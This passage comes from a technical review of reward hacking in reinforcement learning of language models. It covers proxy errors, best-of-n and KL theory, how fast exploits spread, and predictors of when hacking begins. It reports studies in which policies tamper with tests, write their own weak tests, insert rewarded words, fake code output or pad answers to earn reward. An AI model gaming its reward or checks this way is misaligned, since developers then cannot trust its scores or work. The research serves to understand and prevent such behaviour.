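The largest error is 0.90 for both proxies. Proxy A makes it on output e, which the reference policy produces once in 200 answers. Proxy B makes it on output a, the worst output and also the most common. Best-of-n gives these average true rewards:

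| n | Selecting with proxy A | Selecting with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, a small n mostly replaces outputs a and b with c, the best one. At n = 8, c wins 55% of the time. The overrated outputs d and e are less likely to be drawn when n is small, but by n = 64 one of them wins 93% of the time. With proxy B, output a wins whenever it is drawn, which happens 75% of the time even at n = 2.

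Optimizing with a KL penalty changes true reward in the same way. The policy that best balances proxy reward against KL divergence multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(λ × proxy reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where λ grows as the penalty weakens. With proxy A, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at λ = 20, the weakest penalty in the example. With proxy B, true reward falls from the start.

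An accuracy benchmark could easily favor the wrong proxy here. If all ten pairs of outputs count equally, proxy A ranks 50% of them correctly and proxy B 60%. If pairs count in proportion to how often the reference policy would produce them, the figures are 94% and 21%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmarks use a fixed collection of outputs, whereas training applies the reward to whatever the current policy writes. But even the weighted figure doesn't show that proxy A fails at large n, because its errors affect outputs that start out rare and become common as n grows.

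### Accuracy among the best outputs

Proxy A fails because it misjudges the outputs to which it gives the highest scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show how much more such errors matter than others. They express each output's true reward as its rank among the reference policy's outputs, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of them. They then suppose that the proxy uses the same scale but gives some scores to the wrong outputs. If g(u) is the true reward of the output with proxy score u, the best policy under a KL penalty has

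average true reward = ∫ g(u) e^(λu) du / ∫ e^(λu) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The KL divergence depends only on λ, so misplacing scores changes what the policy gains without changing what it spends. At λ = 10, the output with the top score has 148 times the weight of one with a middling score, and 22,000 times the weight of one with the bottom score.

For the proxies that reverse half of the ranking, the formula gives:

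| KL in nats | Perfect proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Reversing the proxy's ranking of the worse half of outputs never lowers the true reward by more than about 0.02. If the better half is reversed instead, the true reward starts to fall at about 0.6 nats and eventually loses its whole gain. Yet both proxies rank 75% of pairs correctly and have a correlation of 0.75 with the true reward. Zhang and colleagues found that a proxy that ranks only the best tenth of outputs correctly performs nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL.

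The theorem assumes that the proxy gives equally good outputs equal scores. Real graders don't, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base on rubric rewards. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by comparing two answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. For one medical question, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 refined some rubrics using pairs of good answers and others using pairs of great answers from a stronger model.

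In the cleanest comparison, which uses one pair of answers per prompt, rubrics refined with good answers were more accurate on weak outputs (67.9% against 66.7%), while those refined with great answers were more accurate on strong outputs (45.8% against 42.2%). These figures count ties as errors, so a value below 50% doesn't mean worse than guessing. Training with the rubrics refined with great answers produced the better policy in all three domains. On medical prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred that policy's answers to Qwen3-8B's 26.5% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the policy trained with rubrics refined with good answers.

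Better rubrics also delayed the breakdown. In longer runs on medical and financial prompts, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs of great answers didn't decline until late in training. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the winners, but separate medical and financial benchmarks showed the same pattern. Refining with four less varied pairs gave slightly higher accuracy on strong outputs (49.2% against 47.9%) but a worse policy, so accuracy on those outputs can't be the whole explanation.

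*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards because averages can hide disagreements between them on the highest-scoring outputs.

### Correlation that holds only under the reference policy

People usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they are used to seeing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy then earns less true reward than the reference policy did. By this definition, proxy A from the five-output example is a proxy that can be hacked, with a correlation of 0.93, while proxy B doesn't count as a proxy because its correlation is −0.43.

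In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which go together under normal driving. After optimization, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the original correlation contained no information about that behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an extremal failure. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same collapse when they trained a language model against a small reward model without a KL penalty. The median score from a larger reward model, which served as the true reward, fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

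The correlation still has some predictive value close to the reference policy. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, taken under the new policy, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL when a policy favors outputs that used to be rare.

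For proxy A, the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.61 at n = 8, where the actual value is 0.68, and at least 0.32 at n = 64, where the actual value is 0.35. At n = 100 it guarantees only 0.18, below the starting value of 0.31, and true reward has in fact dropped to 0.29. Computing the bound requires the true reward of the reference policy's outputs but not of the new policy's. In this example, the bound stops guaranteeing an improvement at about the point where true reward falls below its starting value. In general it can be far more pessimistic, and a negative bound doesn't prove that quality has fallen.

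### Predicting breakdown before training

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how they overoptimized. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) observe that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought an equal gain in their practical usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts the trained model's performance from tasks that take less compute than training it, including human preferences and problems with checkable answers.

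Other tests are designed to measure overoptimization directly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure called γ. The paper runs best-of-n on math problems with n up to 1,024, and fits Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the proxy reward and the true reward. γ is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one, so a perfect proxy has γ = 0. Across 14 reward models, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in the results of reinforcement learning. But γ counts any gap between the curves, so it can be high because the proxy's scores are inflated, even if the true reward doesn't decline.

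Measuring γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 model runs, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that could predict it with less computation. They tried 16 designs, all of which test whether a reward model scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. The worst design, which pairs a human-written solution with a wrong one from a raw version of GPT-4, explained 3% of the variation in γ for one of their two policies. The best design, which explained 94%, uses three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models and gives credit only if every correct solution outscores every incorrect one.

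Length accounts for part of the difference. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well on the worst design by detecting style instead of mistakes. Kim and colleagues nevertheless advise against choosing a benchmark only for its match with γ. One design that matched γ very closely explained 74% of the variation in reinforcement learning results, while another design explained 83%.

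Neither γ nor a benchmark tells a developer how much quality a given amount of optimization will bring. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast this from a few hundred outputs that several people have rated. Their formula for the gain in human ratings at a KL of d nats is

gain = A√d + Bd

A gives the curve's initial slope and is proportional to the covariance of proxy and quality. B determines how the curve bends, and depends mostly on whether outputs with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than average. The two half-reversed proxies have the same A, 0.306, but B is −0.125 when the errors affect the better half and +0.125 when they affect the worse half. At 0.10 nats, the formula predicts gains of 0.084 and 0.109, both within 0.002 of the exact values. On real ratings of summaries, translations and stories,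 including B reduced the average forecasting error by 6% to 34%.

Choi and colleagues checked the forecasts only for very gentle optimization, up to 0.10 nats, while best-of-2 already uses about 0.19. For the proxy with errors in the better half, extending the formula beyond that range would put the peak at 1.5 nats, more than twice the true figure. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and measured quality with a separate reward model, the gain was about half of what ideal optimization would have produced at the same KL.

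A test for specific failures has the best record so far. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) studied robots trained with reward models that score camera images. In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. The reward model looked reliable overall, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

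Luo and colleagues use the same reweighting by e^(λ × proxy reward) to predict which failures will increase. When λ is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average proxy reward exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. Before training, the average proxy reward was 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts, so the rule predicts more wrong-drawer attempts. Training raised their share from 14% to 25%. The success rate also rose, by 10 percentage points, so a developer watching only that rate would not have noticed the problem.

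In a stacking task, the rule predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. The wrong cube's share rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The check took at most 512 trials of the untrained robot, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

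This check works only if someone names the failure in advance and the reference policy produces it often enough to measure. A sample of 500 outputs from the five-output model would contain output e only two or three times, although optimizing against proxy A makes e almost the only output. A sample from the reference policy will probably not contain an exploit that is much rarer than that.

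## When training finds a flaw and how fast it spreads

Reinforcement learning trains a policy only on the outputs it samples, so an error in the reward has no effect until the policy samples an output that the reward scores too highly. A grader can therefore have a serious flaw for a whole training run without doing any harm. Once a sample earns a high score because of the flaw, training makes that kind of output more likely, so later steps sample it more often and reward it again.

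GRPO can strongly reinforce an exploit the first time it appears. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem. Seven fail honestly and get a reward of 0, and one exploits a flaw and gets 1. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the exploit's score is (1 − 0.125)/0.354 = 2.47. On an easier problem, where five honest answers also pass, the same exploit scores only 0.54. If all eight answers pass or all fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

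The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an update on one problem can make the exploit more likely on others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this growth mathematically for an idealized form of training with tiny, noise-free steps. Their checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then

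growth rate of ln(q/(1−q)) = p(1−p) × (L + qD)

D, which is never negative, measures how much the weight changes that favor accepted errors differ from those that favor correct answers. Because q multiplies D, accepted errors add more to their own growth as they become more common. L is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct ones. L can also be negative, and may then be large enough to stop the errors from spreading. While accepted errors are rare, whether they spread depends mostly on L.

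As a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward signal, reward can rise while correctness falls. For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 52% and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 14%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 44.7%.

### Which flaw comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether one can predict which flaw a policy will exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with an LLM judge comparing each answer to a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept strings that contain no answer at all. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of these strings and calculated the *exposure* of each:

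exposure = samples per step × share of samples with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

In one run with 256 samples per step, the policy produced one pattern in 2.1% of samples and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure was 3.3 rewarded samples per step. The judge accepted a second pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.6% of samples, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 60 and never took up the second.

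The untrained model almost never produced any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them in varying amounts. The policy then exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, always starting with the one that had the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began. The constant in that relationship didn't carry over perfectly to six later runs with far fewer planted examples, where exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

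All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. The more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's GRPO score was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, which may also have contributed.

A policy sometimes exploits a second flaw after the first. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern became more common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. When most answers in a group already use the first exploit, the group's average reward is high, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can beat it.

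### How rare is safe?

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a simple test of rarity. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word.

| Secretly rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
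|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories at step 100 and still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare exploits only take longer. The starting shares all match counts out of 640 stories. If the sample was 640 stories, the starting share for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

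A policy that rarely samples an exploit may still not learn it within a fixed number of steps. At 128 samples per step, a policy that writes "Tuesday" stories 0.16% of the time produces one about every five steps. Lyu and colleagues' original model produced one of their patterns in 19 of 174,760 answers, or about once every 36 steps, and the judge would have rejected some of those. Their three runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

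### Why some biases take longer to find

A bias can also spread because it happens to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues studied this in CHERRL, the environment where they planted biases in a grader. One LLM judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a 0.5 bonus if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings.

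To explain the differences in onset, they measured how closely each feature went with success during the first 60 steps. Let B mean that an answer has the feature and T that it succeeds at the task, which they define as a score above 0.5 without the bonus. The *odds ratio* is

odds ratio = [P(B|T) / (1 − P(B|T))] ÷ [P(B|not T) / (1 − P(B|not T))]

If 20% of successful answers and 10% of failed answers have the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.111, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in failed answers.

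| Task | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each task, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature is common in good answers, training reinforces the feature along with the answers, even before the bonus has much effect. This resembles a positive L in Moya and colleagues' formula. Self-praise was more common in failures, so training for the task discouraged it.

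Six runs of one small model are weak evidence for this. If the odds ratio were unrelated to onset, the orders in both tasks would still match the prediction one time in 36. The ratio also depends on when and how one measures it. Wang and colleagues repeated the layout and health-word runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and calculated the ratio over the first 30 steps as well as the first 60. The layout bias had the higher ratio in five of the six resulting comparisons, but its onset was always much later. This may be because the two biases belong to different tasks, but it means that an odds ratio from one task can't predict an onset in another.

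The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is. The policy never exploited two of the biases, tone in the instruction task and layout in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that both features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in time.

Self-praise took longest to appear in both tasks but harmed the policy most. Compared with training without a planted bias, it lowered the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 33.3 to 23.7 and the HealthBench score from 47.4 to 36.1. No other bias lowered either score by more than 6 points.

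### Growth after onset

Wang and colleagues use *discoverability* for how long a bias takes to appear and *exploitability* for how fast it then grows. Most of the biases spread quickly after onset. With the standard bonus, the share of high-scoring answers in the health task that contained the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. But the layout bias took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

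The likely reason is that Qwen3-4B had trouble producing the layout. When Wang and colleagues asked it directly for each feature, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for particular words, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for layout. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the layout bias from step 316 to step 262, but the climb from 20% to 30% still took about 140 steps. For the rewarded words in the health task, the same change moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. Layout was the only feature that was hard to produce, so the link between difficulty and slow growth rests on a single example.

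### How the recipe moves the onset

Even with the same flaw and the same starting policy, the onset of hacking depends on the training *recipe*. The recipe includes the prompts and their order, the number of samples per prompt, the learning rate and similar settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems, using 33 recipes and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs the policy could earn full reward by supplying its own weak test, and in the rest by memorizing the examples in the problem statement. *SimHack* defines the onset as the first step where at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

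A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point than one that hacked less. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns competing within a single run, where all the patterns share the same learning rate, problems and other training settings.

Hacking began earlier with more samples per prompt, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. But going from 16 samples per prompt to 64 also quadruples the number of samples in each step, so hacking that begins after fewer steps may not begin after fewer samples. The learning rate and the order of the prompts also affected when hacking began. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end of training, when few correct answers remain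 to compete with the exploit.

Their simulator predicts the onset of a planned run without training the model. For every prompt it keeps three probabilities: that the policy answers correctly, hacks, or does something else. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the prompts that the recipe would use next.
2. Draw a set of outcomes for each prompt from its current probabilities.
3. Score the outcomes relative to each other, as GRPO does.
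4. Update the probabilities for all prompts, including those not in the current batch.

The last step requires estimates of how much a success or a hack on one prompt changes behavior on the others. Deng and colleagues fitted these estimates to ten real runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes for training the 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each recipe 100 times. They took the starting probabilities from samples of the larger model before training.

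The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator put the recipes in exactly the right order. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because repeated runs of the same recipe differ so much.

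One of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both predicted its onset with no error, most likely because no run reached the threshold and every run's onset was set to the final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders from a set they had designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones, and the policy legitimately solved slightly more problems before then. The simulator works only for recipes that draw on the same pool of prompts as the runs it was trained on, so a new task requires new reference runs.

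It also estimates which prompts do most to spread hacking to other prompts, and these aren't necessarily the ones whose failures are most common. In the runs where the policy could memorize examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common at first. Blatant memorization was much rarer but came to dominate.

Hacking may also spread between problems more readily in some model families than in others. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, reports that it was unexpectedly difficult to get Qwen3 models to hack across about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized hacking much more readily. Deng and colleagues did see widespread hacking in Qwen3, perhaps because a single exploit worked on all the problems in a run.

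### Does cheating begin when progress stops?

If honest answers stop earning more reward, an exploit has less competition. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied when exploits appear, using an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy can also pass by tampering with the puzzle or the test. The true reward is easy to compute because a program can check the original puzzle.

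Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and both began when their true reward leveled off. Two others began to cheat only after fine-tuning on worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Their true reward dropped as the cheating began, possibly because cheating replaced honest solutions. So cheating doesn't always start at a plateau, and we can't tell from the timing alone whether a plateau causes it.

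Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the cause by making honest reward scarcer. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them alter the tests. Both models tried this from the start but failed, because their own solutions didn't pass the altered tests. They turned to honest solutions for a while, then went back to altering the tests and succeeded. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count toward each update, the lower the limit, the sooner successful hacking began. With easier problems, one model never returned to hacking, but the other did.

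Easier problems can also produce a lasting reduction in hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that an easier set of coding problems slowed hacking and lowered its final rate. Extending training from 400 to 800 steps didn't change that rate.

But easy tasks don't protect against every flaw. Prime Intellect also gave its model a writing task with explicit rules and secretly rewarded it for using the word "silver". When the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy, half the outputs contained the word by step 38. In two versions that the model could satisfy from the start, this took 47 and 51 steps. When the model could still gradually improve at following the rules, it took 58 and 77 steps. Each result appears to come from a single run.

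The difference probably comes from how the exploit is rewarded. In the coding experiments, an exploit earns the same reward as a correct solution, so it gains little on problems that the policy can already solve. The reward for "silver" is added to the task reward, as are the bonuses in CHERRL. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers, so when every answer already gets full marks for the task, it trains only on the extra reward.

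### What belongs to the reward and what to the recipe

Lyu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by training the same starting policies with the same recipe against different judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited one judge in all three runs and another in only one of three. The first judge accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the second accepted them on 13% and 37%. Yet the first judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

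The reward determines which wrong outputs earn points, how often, and whether they can score higher than an honest answer. The training recipe determines how many chances the policy gets to find such outputs, how strongly each update reinforces them, and how many honest successes compete with them. In Deng and colleagues' runs, changing only the recipe nearly doubled the time to onset.

The starting policy also matters, because it determines how often an exploit appears at first. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Cheating spread most slowly with the 5% sets. When they removed every cheating example from the o4-mini solutions, a model that otherwise ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles hardly cheated at all, even with the same reward and reinforcement learning recipe.

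The onset step therefore depends on the reward, the recipe and the starting policy. To compare two rewards by their onset, a developer has to keep the recipe and starting policy fixed and repeat the runs, since even five runs of one recipe predicted the next five poorly.

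## Checkers, reward models, judges and self-generated rewards compared

Developers commonly assume that verifiable rewards withstand more optimization than reward models or LLM judges. *What Broke & Why* gives the usual reasons. A program returns the same score every time and takes almost no resources to run, whereas a reward model is an approximation with flaws the policy can find. *Checking the Checkers* cites stronger claims from a paper that calls exact answer matching unhackable and a survey that says verifiable rewards nearly eliminate reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler.

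The cleanest test would train one policy against every kind of reward using the same training recipe. The experiments below compare only a few rewards at a time, so much of the evidence comes from separate runs that also differ in policy and recipe.

### Long runs with verifiable rewards

Most verifiable rewards pay 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The strongest evidence for optimizing them at length comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of the run:

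R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The second half of the run closely followed the prediction, and scores on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose too. This curve only levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves for reward models rise and then fall.

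The held-out problems used the same kind of checker as the training problems, so they could not expose a flaw in it. This matters little for math problems whose answer is a single number, because the policy still has to produce the right number.

Ai2 extended the training of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, using 224 GPUs for 21 more days, according to VentureBeat. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that performance had not fully leveled off when Ai2 ran out of compute. The AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. AIML-TUDA similarly trained the 7-billion-parameter version for 1,850 more steps to produce *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, which improved in instruction following and safety while its reasoning held steady.

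Chat quality fell during the same training, so even a checker that grades every answer correctly can fail to protect qualities it doesn't measure. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.6 before reinforcement learning, 74.2 after 750 steps and 69.1 after 2,300. The last figure equals its score before the DPO stage, so reinforcement learning had erased DPO's gain on this benchmark. Ai2 also saw chat quality fall when it trained a smaller model only on precise instructions. Mixing in other tasks, including chat graded by an LLM judge, kept the smaller model's AlpacaEval score high, but the larger model's score fell even though its training used that mixture.

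The training recipe can also make a policy worse under a verifiable reward. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 samples per prompt lowered the model's math scores, while training with 512 kept raising them.

Their explanation, based on a simplified model of a single update, is that rewarding the sampled outputs can take probability away from correct ones that were not sampled. A solution that the policy writes 0.5% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of 16 samples, but from only 8% of groups of 512. This can happen even if the checker has no flaws.

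### Noisy and incomplete checkers

Math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, rule-based math checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, though at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, often with an unexpected format or notation. Tests for code more often err by accepting wrong solutions. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

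If errors are random, a simple formula gives their effect. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. The difference, which is what GRPO learns from, is

J = 1 − a − b

On the MATH-500 benchmark, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. An LLM grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives J, which is 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the grader. In theory, grading errors only slow learning as long as J is positive. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

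Some policies tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was 0.4. The Qwen result may overstate how much noise models in general can tolerate. In another study, purely random rewards raised the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, and the model may have seen the problems before.

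Wrong answer keys lowered accuracy more consistently when the wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were.

Incomplete tests don't always do harm. In one experiment, tests that let some wrong short programs pass inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

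### When the policy exploits a checker

Checker errors become dangerous when the policy can trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO. Moderate random noise only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also only delayed it, because the policy stopped using that format.

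When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, accuracy stopped improving early. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so rewards no longer differed between right and wrong answers and the policy had nothing more to learn from.

When the checker also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, accuracy depended on the word. Accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker and 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", which the policy put in front of mostly sound arithmetic. It fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", as the policy began to write code that it couldn't run, followed by an invented output. Accuracy could collapse in this way even when the checker made very few errors at the start.

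The loss of accuracy tracked the word's frequency before training multiplied by the advantage that outputs containing it had over others. This resembles the exposure measure that Lyu and colleagues used to predict which flaw a policy finds. When the checker rewarded the word only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Checkers without planted errors have failed too. *Checking the Checkers* describes a logic task in which the policy should state the rule behind a set of labeled examples. The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels, so policies learned to list the labels instead. The proxy and true rewards began to diverge at about step 250 and were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a valid proof is worth little if that statement doesn't express the intended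 problem.

The gap can be wider when the policy acts in an environment. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models in small text grids, where a program computes both a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wants. In a tomato-watering task, GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41, without any training on the task. Reinforcement learning on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters widened these gaps, because the policies settled on a rewarding strategy before trying the safer one. Part of the gap in the untrained models may come from the prompts, which didn't state the goal. In a racing task, stating the goal raised another model's hidden score from −9 to 22.

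The claim that verifiable rewards are safe to optimize for a long time holds up best for math problems with a known final answer. It fails when the program checks something easier than the task, or when the policy can change the test, as in the puzzle and coding experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and by Wu and Tang.

### Reward models and length bias

A reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual training method assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains:

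P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This method rewards any feature that predicts the winner. Suppose the longer of two answers wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model can detect no other difference between them. The best fit then gives the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points more. If longer answers win 75% of the time, the bonus is 1.10 points. A policy can increase its reward by adding words, and it can write answers longer than any in the comparisons, where the reward model has to extrapolate. In the run by Li, Chang and colleagues, such a bias pushed answers to the length limit within 60 steps.

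At least one reward model leans toward rejecting answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that AceMath-7B-RM, which scores math solutions, rejected 39.2% of correct answers in one test and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted, so they may have been unusually easy to spot.

### Judges and rubrics

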